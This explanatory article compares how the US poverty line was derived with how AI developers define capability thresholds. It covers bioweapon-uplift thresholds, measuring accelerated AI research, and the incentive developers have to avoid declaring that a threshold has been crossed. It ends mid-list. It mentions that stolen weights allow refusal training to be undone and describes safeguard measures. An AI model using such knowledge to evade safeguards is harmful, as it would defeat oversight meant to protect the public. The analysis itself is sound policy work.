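# Dangerous capability thresholds for AI and the history of the US poverty line

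## The official US poverty line and AI capability thresholds

The official US poverty line is a set of income levels below which the federal government counts a family as poor. An AI capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards for an AI model. A researcher at the Social Security Administration developed the poverty line as a working measure in the early 1960s, and the government still uses it with fairly small changes. Capability thresholds date from 2023. Both set a cutoff on something that comes in degrees, hardship or danger, and money or duties depend on which side a case falls. Sixty years of argument over the poverty line provide a detailed record of what happens once people depend on such a cutoff.

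### The poverty line

The official US poverty line is a set of 48 dollar amounts, which the Census Bureau calls poverty thresholds. They vary by family size, number of children and, for one- and two-person households, whether the head is 65 or older. The Bureau adds up the pre-tax cash income of all relatives who live together and classifies them all as in poverty if the total is below their family's threshold. The total excludes food assistance, housing subsidies and tax credits. The thresholds are the same throughout the country and rise each year with consumer prices. For 2025, the average threshold for a family of four was $32,970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026).

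The government uses the poverty thresholds to count people in poverty. To decide who qualifies for help, it uses a second set of numbers, the poverty guidelines, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issues every January. The *Annual Update of the HHS Poverty Guidelines* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, sets the guideline for a family of four at $33,000 in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. The guidelines are higher for Alaska ($41,250) and Hawaii ($37,950), while the thresholds have never had separate figures for those states.

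The two numbers for a family of four are only $30 apart because one is calculated from the other. In January the Census Bureau has not yet published final thresholds for the year just ended, so the department takes the latest ones it has, adds a year's inflation (2.63 percent this time), rounds the results and evens out the steps between family sizes. It also uses one figure for each family size, whatever the mix of adults and children. A 1981 law requires the department to update the figures at least once a year.

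The gap is small, but it can matter for people with incomes near the line. Someone living alone on $16,000 in 2025 was $330 below the average one-person threshold of $16,330, so by that average they were poor in the Census Bureau's statistics. A programme that admitted only people below the 2026 one-person guideline of $15,960 would turn the same person away because their income was $40 above it.

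Many programmes set their income limit at a multiple of the guideline. At 185 percent, one of the multiples the department mentions, a family of four could qualify with an income of up to $61,050. *A Guide to Interpreting Recent Developments to Poverty Measures* (Wimer, Johnson and Smeeding, 2026) lists some of the programmes that depend on the guidelines: Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, Affordable Care Act marketplace insurance plans, and SNAP food assistance. Together they cover tens of millions of people.

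Programmes use the poverty guidelines, which are based on the official thresholds, to decide who is eligible, but this use was not part of the official definition. In its 1978 directive on the poverty measure, the Office of Management and Budget reserved the measure for statistics and said that no one should read it as a requirement for running programmes. The Census Bureau also calls its thresholds "a statistical yardstick" and warns against treating them as a full account of what a family needs.

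The Bureau released its figures for 2025 in September 2026. The official poverty rate was 10.2 percent, or 34.5 million people, down from 10.7 percent the year before. That is the lowest rate since the series began in 1959, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that falling response rates to the underlying survey have pushed the estimates down since 2020. The Bureau also publishes a Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), which uses newer thresholds and counts more of the resources families have to spend. The SPM rate was 13.1 percent, unchanged from 2024. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What to Watch for in Next Week’s Release of Census Data* gives an SPM threshold of $41,701 for two adults and two children who rent in an area of average cost, well above the official line. The guidelines are still based on the official thresholds and do not use the SPM.

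Six dates outline how the current situation arose. Fisher's *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds* (1997) covers the first five, and the Congressional Research Service covers the last.

- 1963: Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration begins to develop the thresholds, which she derives from the cost of a minimal food budget. The year is also the base year for her figures.
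- 1965: Orshansky publishes her analysis in January. In May the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency at the centre of President Johnson's War on Poverty, adopts the thresholds as a working definition.
- 1969: The Bureau of the Budget, forerunner of the Office of Management and Budget, makes a slightly revised version the government's official statistical definition of poverty.
- 1981: The government cuts the number of thresholds from 124 to 48, mainly by dropping the separate lines for farm families and for families headed by women. The law on annual updates to the guidelines dates from the same year.
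- 1995: A National Academy of Sciences panel, which began its work after a request from a congressional committee, proposes a new way of measuring poverty.
- 2011: The Census Bureau publishes its first report on the SPM, which draws on the panel's proposal. The official measure stays in place beside it.

### Capability thresholds

An AI capability threshold is part of a rule of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which X is the ability to advise a malicious person without expertise so well that this person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y has two parts. The developer may offer the model to the public only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also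 protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot yet do both must wait until it can.

The rule appeals partly because people can accept it while disagreeing about whether or when such a model will exist. People who expect one within a year can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never exist have agreed to little more than some testing. The rule also lets companies avoid precautions that weaker models do not need, and their engineers can see which protections they will have to build and roughly by when.

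Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first set of such rules in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies the same year. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

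Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", while OpenAI has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before a model's release, and a "Critical" one, which requires them during development. Companies also differ in how firmly they commit to safeguards, and the most prominent commitment has weakened. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the company in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still pairs each capability threshold with safeguards, but it now separates them into two columns. One lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and the other lists more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone.

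Governments have started to require frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to create and publish frameworks. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model in question has not yet reached. Both California and Europe leave it to developers to set the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

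### Indicator, cut-off and consequence

A poverty line built around a 1960s food budget and a capability threshold built around a test of an AI model's knowledge of virology have the same three parts. The indicator is what someone measures. The cut-off is the value of the indicator at which the classification changes. The consequence is whatever follows from that change.

| | Poverty thresholds | Poverty guidelines | AI capability threshold |
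|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Family's cash income before tax | Income, as each programme defines it | Results of tests on the model |
| Cut-off | 48 dollar amounts, averaging $32,970 for a family of four | $33,000 for a family of four, or a multiple of it | Usually an ability described in words; in a few frameworks, a score |
| Consequence | The family enters the poverty count | The family may qualify for help | The developer must strengthen safeguards or wait |

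The indicator in each column is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Low cash income stands in for hunger and eviction. In the weapons example, the ideal test would give amateurs a model and see whether they managed to build the weapon. No one can run that test responsibly, so developers mostly ask their models questions about biology and chemistry instead.

The choice of proxy and cut-off can greatly affect how people or systems are classified. The official measure and the SPM are both meant to count the poor, and they use the same survey. Yet 6.9 million people are poor only by the official measure, and 16.7 million are poor only by the SPM, so the two measures classify more than 23 million people differently.

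The table also shows that a rule can be exact in one part and vague in another. The guidelines give the cut-off to the dollar, but the Department of Health and Human Services leaves the definition of "income" to each programme. AI frameworks tend to describe an alarming ability and the response to it, but add the measurement later or not at all. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In its announcement of the February revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests can no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they do not show that it is high either. Because the tests were inconclusive, the company used its judgement and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

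One obvious remedy for a poor indicator or an outdated cut-off is to revise it. Without revision, it can stay in use for decades. The official poverty thresholds still rest on what families spent on food in 1955, and the government has since adjusted them for prices without recalculating them. AI tests can go out of date much faster. A large laboratory study that Anthropic supported took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

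But whoever can revise a cut-off can also move it for convenience, and they are often the ones who would pay. The federal government publishes the poverty line and also funds the programmes that use it. An AI developer typically writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and bears the cost of the safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause.

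Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while the poverty thresholds have had one modest overhaul since 1969. Neither number is a fault by itself, since a company learning quickly about a new technology should revise its rules, and a stable poverty line lets researchers compare 2025 with 1959. The difficulty is telling an honest correction from a convenient one, preferably before the new threshold takes effect. How can a threshold with serious consequences be kept accurate without letting those it binds change it at will?

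## How the poverty line was calculated

Knowing how a cut-off was first calculated helps to tell an honest correction of it from a convenient one. The poverty line's origins are unusually well documented. Orshansky published her method and most of her doubts about it in *Counting the Poor* (January 1965). *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds and Their Subsequent History* (Fisher, 1992) later reconstructed her choices from memos, drafts and conversations with her. A non-farm family of four needed a little over $1,000 a year for a minimal diet. Orshansky multiplied that amount by three, which gave a poverty line of about $3,130 for 1963.

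### A measure for a study of children

In 1963 the Social Security Administration gave Orshansky an in-house study of poverty among children. No generally accepted measure of poverty existed, so she made a "crude" one to specify which children she meant. She did not set out to define poverty for the whole country. According to *Remembering Mollie Orshansky* (2008), she had already spent years at the Department of Agriculture and had written a major section of the report on the food survey that she would later rely on. In 1960 she had used much the same method to draft a reply to a senator who wanted to know what it cost a retired couple to live, but almost nobody noticed.

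In January 1964 the President's Council of Economic Advisers proposed a poverty line of $3,000 for families of every size. By that rule an elderly couple with $2,900 were poor, while a couple with four small children and $3,100 were not. This bothered Orshansky, who extended her measure from families with children to the whole population. Under her measure 34.5 million people were poor in 1963, close to the 33.4 million under the Council's, but the number of poor children was 15 million instead of 10.8 million.

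Orshansky suggested that treating different types of family consistently might matter even more than where the line stood. That view is sensible when comparing groups, but much harder to accept when deciding whether a particular family gets help.

### From a food budget to a poverty line

Orshansky based the poverty line on food because it was the only necessity for which experts agreed on the minimum a family needs. Without agreed minimums for housing, clothing, medical care and other needs, she could not price each item and add up the total. The Department of Agriculture published food plans that listed the weekly quantities people of each age and sex needed for an adequate diet at several levels of cost. She started from the cheapest, the economy plan, which the department had introduced in 1961 for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". At January 1964 prices, it cost an average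 of $4.60 per person per week, or 22 cents a meal.

On that budget, a mother cooking for a family of four could use about a pound of meat, poultry or fish a day for the whole family, and fewer than two dozen eggs a week. Any coffee her husband bought at work or milk the children had at school came out of the same budget. The foods on the plan were nutritious, but a family had to choose and cook them with great skill. Fisher reports that families who spent that amount had only about one chance in ten of getting a good diet.

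For a couple with two young children, the plan came to about $1,033 a year. (Marketplace (2014) gives this figure but attributes it to the "thrifty" food plan, which the department did not introduce until 1975.) Orshansky then needed a way to get from food to everything else. In the Department of Agriculture's 1955 survey of household food consumption, families of three or more people spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. So she multiplied by three:

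$1,033 × 3 = $3,099

She published this as $3,100. The more familiar $3,130 is an average over all non-farm families of four, including those with three adults and one child. That average allowed each person roughly 70 cents a day for food and $1.40 for everything else.

### Whose third?

The multiplier is based on the average share of income that families at all income levels spent on food, which was one third. Poor families generally spend a larger share on food than others do, a pattern known as Engel's law after the nineteenth-century German statistician Ernst Engel. Fisher lists the claim that poor families spent a third of their income on food among the most common errors about the poverty line.

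The error matters because a line based on what poor families spent would have been lower. If they spent half their income on food, for example, the multiplier would be two and the line for an average family of four would fall to about $2,090. If hardship forced poor families to spend an even larger share on food, the multiplier would shrink further, and measured poverty would fall because the poor were worse off.

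Orshansky started with an average family that has to cut back. She assumed that when the family's food spending was minimal but adequate, the rest of its spending would be too. For example, a hypothetical family has $6,000 after tax and spends $2,000 on food and $4,000 on other things. It then cuts its food spending by 48 percent to $1,040, roughly the cost of the economy plan. If it cuts everything else by the same percentage, it spends $2,080 on other things and $3,120 in total. Food is still a third of the total, so the poverty line is three times the food budget, whatever income the family started with.

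Fisher calls this method normative rather than empirical. It uses the spending habits of average families to set a standard for what should count as enough, and does not describe how poor families divide their money.

### What each judgement was worth

Orshansky could have made several of these choices differently, and the table shows how that would have changed the 1963 line for a non-farm family of four. The $4,005 figure is her own, and the two estimates below it apply the higher multiplier to her food budgets.

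| Her choice | Alternative | Effect on the $3,130 line |
|---|---|---|
| Economy food plan | Low-cost food plan | $4,005 |
| Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of just over 4 | About $4,200 |
| Economy plan and multiplier of 3 | Low-cost plan and multiplier of just over 4 | About $5,400 |
| Compare the line with income before tax | Compare it with income after tax | Same line, but more families below it |
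| Cut food and other spending equally | Cut other spending less than food | Higher, by an unknown amount |

The low-cost plan was the next cheapest after the economy plan, at $5.90 per person per week. Welfare agencies had used it for years to set food allowances. Orshansky calculated a full set of thresholds from each plan and published both. About 50 million people fell below the low-cost thresholds, and 34.5 million fell below the economy thresholds. The government adopted the economy set, although Orshansky had described the low-cost set as "probably more realistic" in a May 1964 memo and told Fisher in 1994 that she had preferred it.

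A 1960–61 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics supported a higher multiplier than Orshansky's. It found that urban families spent nearly a fourth of their after-tax income on food, which implies a multiplier of just over four. Orshansky had good reason to be wary of that figure, because the Bureau asked families about a whole year's food spending, and such questions usually produced lower totals than the Department of Agriculture's detailed checklist of a single week's food. But she also thought that part of the difference was real, because incomes had risen in the six years between the surveys. To that extent, the newer survey was a better guide to the country in 1963. Her choice was defensible but not clearly right.

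She also noticed that multiplying the economy plan by four gives about the same answer as multiplying the low-cost plan by three. Changing either choice therefore raises the line to $4,000 or slightly more, so $3,130 was at the low end of what she could have justified.

The multiplier compared food spending with income after tax, but the only good national survey of incomes recorded them before tax. A family could therefore be counted as above the line even if its after-tax income was below it. Orshansky expected this to give "a conservative underestimate" of poverty. The effect was small at first because most families near the line owed little or no federal income tax, although some paid payroll or state taxes. In *The Poverty Measure* (1988), Orshansky listed the mismatch as still unresolved more than twenty years later. By then she was concerned that it disadvantaged the working poor relative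 to people living on untaxed benefits.

Orshansky was bluntest about the assumption of equal cuts. Fisher quotes her calling it "a big assumption" once and an "unproved assertion" another time. Housing was the obvious difficulty, because a family can save money by eating worse food, but its landlord is unlikely to accept less rent. If the family in the invented example could cut its other spending by only 40 percent, it would need $3,440 instead of $3,120. She had no data showing the right percentage, so she openly kept the simple assumption.

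Orshansky multiplied the food budget of two-person families by 3.7, because such families spent 27 percent of their income on food in the 1955 survey. She used no multiplier for people living alone and set their line at 80 percent of the line for a couple, because one person cannot halve a couple's rent. She set the line for farm families at 60 percent of the non-farm line, since they grew much of their own food and most of them counted their housing as part of the farm business. For families with children, she deliberately assumed ages that made the children cost more to feed than those in two-thirds of such families, because growing children soon need more food and the economy food plan left no slack.

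The children's ages raised the line, but the larger choices in the table all kept the line or the poverty count down. Those choices fit Orshansky's stated aim. She thought no one could state exactly how much was enough, but that it should be possible to say with confidence "how much, on an average, is too little". A line with that aim should err on the low side, so that few people could dispute that those below it were poor. The same line is a bad guide to what a family needs to live decently.

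### The same calculation with newer figures

In 1976 a government task force sent Congress a report called *The Measure of Poverty*, which tested how much the line depended on such choices. Orshansky was a member. She redid her calculation for 1974 with revised food plans and a multiplier of 3.4, which came from the Department of Agriculture's 1965 survey. Fisher sets the results beside the official thresholds:

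| Family of four, 1974 | Threshold | Compared with official line |
|---|---|---|
| Official | $5,008 | |
| Thrifty food plan × 3.4 | $6,366 | 27 percent higher |
| Low-cost food plan × 3.4 | $8,118 | 62 percent higher |

The thrifty plan had replaced the economy plan at the same cost level, so the $6,366 figure is the closest to her original method. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 accounts for about 13 of the 27 percentage points, and the newer food plan and its price account for the rest. The year used to price the food also made a difference. In 1979 Orshansky and Carol Fendler of the Census Bureau did a similar calculation with 1975 as the base year instead of 1974, and their line for a family of four was 20 percent above the official one.

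The update would also have raised the share of single people among those counted as poor. The thrifty-plan threshold for a single person under 65 was 51 percent above the official one, nearly twice the percentage increase for a family of four.

The task force also considered combining the low-cost plan with a multiplier of five. It judged both changes to be "within the range of reasonable judgment", yet together they would have more than doubled the thresholds and classified about a third of the population as poor. The report recommended no particular change, but it showed Congress how much the thresholds could vary with reasonable choices, which a single official figure cannot show. Part of the gap between the official thresholds and these alternatives by 1974 was due to the formula's age, as food had become a smaller part of family budgets. But the choice between the two food plans was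 still as much a matter of judgment as it had been in 1963, and that choice alone could still change the line by more than a quarter.

### "Arbitrary, but not unreasonable"

Orshansky described her standard as "arbitrary, but not unreasonable", and later writers have often quoted only the first word. Fisher points out that "arbitrary" can mean that a decision depends on someone's discretion, as when a judge chooses a sentence that the law does not fix, or that it is random or capricious. Orshansky meant that her line depended on discretion, while many of her critics seem to have meant that it was capricious.

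The Heritage Foundation's *The Problems of Measuring Poverty* criticises the official definition for resting "primarily on the judgment of one person". That is broadly true of how the line began, but a committee would also have had to use its judgement to choose between the same two food plans and the same two surveys. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, concluded in 1997 that setting a minimum standard of living "unavoidably requires judgment", although research can narrow the range of sensible answers.

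There is also some evidence that her answer was close to what other people thought at the time. Fisher found twelve poverty or low-income lines that experts had applied to families of four between 1959 and 1964, and eight were between $3,000 and $3,500. The lines were probably not all independent, since people working on the same subject tend to know each other's figures. The Council of Economic Advisers' $3,000 line is a better check than most because Robert Lampman, the economist who worked on it, told Fisher that he had not used Orshansky's number. He had looked at what a full-time worker earned at the minimum wage, the income at which a family of four began to pay tax, and the most generous state welfare payments.

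The evidence on public opinion is more indirect. The Gallup Poll had asked Americans for decades how much a family needed to "get along", but the series that Denton Vaughan used in 1993 had a question about the poverty line itself only for 1989. Vaughan applied the 1989 ratio between the two answers to earlier years, which gave $3,108 for 1963, within about $20 of Orshansky's figure. The match is less exact than it looks, because Vaughan assumed that the ratio had stayed the same for 26 years, but it does suggest that the public would have put the line somewhere near hers.

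Not everyone agreed. *From Hunter to Orshansky* (Fisher 1994) describes a set of lines that Rose Friedman published with the American Enterprise Institute in February 1965, which were about 30 percent lower than Orshansky's. Agreement about $3,000 also does not show that a family could live adequately on it. Orshansky, who knew the food budgets better than almost anyone, preferred a line higher than most of the experts'. The evidence shows that her lower line was consistent with common views at the time and so was not capricious, but it does not show that the line was correct.

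Orshansky's poverty line was not capricious, because she could not have set it at a very different level without changing her reasons for it. She would have needed a different food plan to get $4,005 and a different survey to get about $4,200. Anyone who disagreed could identify the step they objected to and calculate how much it changed the line. But her reasons supported only a range, and the exact figure within it was a convention. Nothing in her argument shows that a family with $3,140 was better off in any way that mattered than one with $3,120.

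An AI developer that requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 80 percent on a virology test is also relying on judgement, as it would be if it chose 70 or 90 percent. Calling the number arbitrary in that sense is a weak objection. It is fairer to ask why the developer chose that test and score, which other scores it considered, and which models would have needed safeguards under each. If the developer cannot answer, even a precise-looking cut-off may well be capricious.

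A careful derivation can also make a number look more certain than it is. Orshansky wrote in 1988 that the link to nutrition and food spending had given "an arbitrary judgment" a "quasi-scientific rationale" that it otherwise lacked. She had warned in 1965 that her cut-offs were suitable for assessing the population at large but did not necessarily apply equally well to each family. Whether her judgement was reasonable therefore depended partly on how people used it, which she had little control over.

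## What a capability threshold has to specify

Anyone can redo Orshansky's calculation from her published method. Checking an AI capability threshold takes more information, because the harm that worries people has usually not happened yet. The table lists the eight things a complete threshold has to specify, with an invented example.

| Element | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
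| Harm | What the developer wants to prevent | A biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people |
| Actor | Who might carry it out | A small group with undergraduate science degrees |
| Capability | What the model could do for them | Guide them through making and using a known weapon |
| Baseline | What the developer compares the model's help with | The same people with a search engine and no AI model |
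| Indicator | What someone measures | Scores in a trial in which half the participants have the model |
| Cut-off | The value at which the classification changes | Participants with the model score twice as high |
| Margin for error | How far short of the cut-off the developer acts | The developer acts at 1.7 times, because the trial is small |
| Consequence | What the developer must then do | It may not release the model until its safeguards pass a stated test |

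Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it, so measuring it requires a baseline that specifies what people have instead of the model. If the comparison group in the example had last year's AI model instead of a search engine, the new model would look less dangerous. Poverty thresholds don't need a baseline, because the Census Bureau only compares a family's income with a dollar amount.

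The poverty line has no margin for error either, and a family one dollar above it is not counted as poor. This does little damage in a count of millions, because mistakes in the two directions partly offset each other. But a developer judges one model at a time, and being too careful with a harmless model does not make up for wrongly clearing a dangerous one.

### Three thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

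Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people without great expertise or resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's wording below comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the source for OpenAI's wording, from its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. The table covers only the thresholds because the companies describe their tests elsewhere.

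| | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "known biological or chemical threats" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Actor | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "'novice' actors" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Capability | Help to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Help to create them | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
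| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | None stated, though "additional" implies one |
| Indicator | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Cut-off | "significantly" | "meaningful" | "severe scale" |
| Margin for error | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Anterola and colleagues think the three thresholds mean roughly the same thing. They are close, but their differences could determine whether a model crosses a particular threshold. Google DeepMind describes the actors by their resources, while OpenAI describes them by their lack of skill, so a trained virologist working alone with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's. A model that was useful only for deploying a weapon could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which covers only creating one.

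None of the three companies gives a number for the cut-off. They use adjectives instead, and these have proved hard to apply. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the threshold for non-novel weapons. It also admitted that an earlier version of its higher threshold, read literally, covered "many models already".

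Anthropic has since rewritten that higher threshold, and the current version is much more complete. The harm is a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The capability is standing in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy still contains no test for this capability. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, its Critical threshold, covers a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people. Google DeepMind has no second level.

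For non-novel weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, and security measures against theft. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. So a developer has to decide what counts as significant twice, first to judge whether its model has crossed the threshold and then to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

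In practice the companies have added some of what their wording lacks. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, and Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. These decisions provide a margin for error, but the companies can choose not to apply it next time. Anthropic also ran trials that compared how well people wrote biological protocols with and without its models, using a preset cut-off of 2. Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so noise may explain both the difference between the two scores and the difference between 1.97 and the cut-off.

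### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is closer to being numerical. It covers AI systems that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company assesses only AI research. The harm is indirect, because very fast AI progress could bring on all the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them.

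One way for models to cross the threshold is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all of its work for $5 billion would count. A model that could replace only nine researchers in ten would not count.

The alternative is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

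- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
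- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate is different from doubling a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently:

3 × 3 = 9-fold progress in one year

9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in two years

A developer moving at twice the baseline rate makes the 81-fold gain in a single year. An 18-fold gain, twice the baseline's ninefold gain, would mean it was moving only about 1.3 times as fast as the baseline.

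The same example shows why Anthropic warns against confusing this with a doubling of researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so the pace of discovery would have to triple for overall progress to double.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure of two to three times. Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumes for simplicity that the two matter about equally. On that assumption, tripling the pace of discovery without extra computing power takes about nine times as much labour. Her range for labour is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier ideas. Her estimate is, as she says, very uncertain, but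 it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

The choice of baseline also matters. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas were running out, but AI tools kept it steady, then AI would have doubled the pace compared with progress without it. Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration.

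### Testing for a doubled rate

The main public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. In outline, an analyst plots the models' scores over time and divides the slope of the recent trend by the slope of the earlier one. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. This assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is hard to verify.

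The answer depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, the line that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. A single jump would not meet Anthropic's last condition, because it gives no reason to expect more acceleration. The single-jump reading no longer fits once he includes the unreleased models, which raise the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

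METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, which is so wide that Anthropic could be nowhere near its threshold (at 1.3) or could have passed it some time ago (at 3). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

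Anthropic's own assessments were also close to the cut-off. In August 2026 it reported publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The policy has no instruction for a case where the best estimate is only 0.03 below the threshold.

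On November 10 Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects. This is sensible because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research is done. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast as they could check a score.

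Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies, under which AI must speed up progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They calculate that this would put a developer 12 months ahead, as would Anthropic's doubling, because three months at five times the normal rate yield 15 months of progress and a year at double the rate yields 24. But the faster burst takes more advanced AI. A developer progressing at about twice the normal rate could be past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of the common minimum.

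### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

METR questioned whether the July models had crossed the threshold and, in the same review, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These views are compatible because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how large the harm may be, whatever the model can do. The risk from a model with dangerous knowledge of biology can change while its capability stays the same. The risk is lower inside a guarded laboratory than on a public website, and it falls again if the companies that make synthetic DNA screen their customers better.

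Published thresholds are defined sometimes by a model's abilities and sometimes by the harm expected from it. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High threshold describes abilities, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

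Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 for using risk thresholds and capability thresholds in sequence. A developer would first decide how much expected harm is too much, then use a model of the risk to set the capability threshold, and then rely mainly on that threshold when deciding about a particular AI system. The process starts with risk because people care about harm, and a limit on harm can be compared across different dangers. Release decisions rely mainly on capability because no one can estimate the probability of a rare attack reliably enough to base each decision on it.

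Orshansky similarly started from an adequate diet and worked back to an income, which the Census Bureau could measure. Both approaches move the uncertainty into the calculation that sets the cut-off, where critics can at least examine it.

### From expected harm to a cut-off

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out such a calculation. For each type of attack, they define expected harm as:

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

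They calculate expected harm with and without AI and add up the differences. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15 percent, expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI has added $80 million.

Their calculation for real cyberattacks has five steps:

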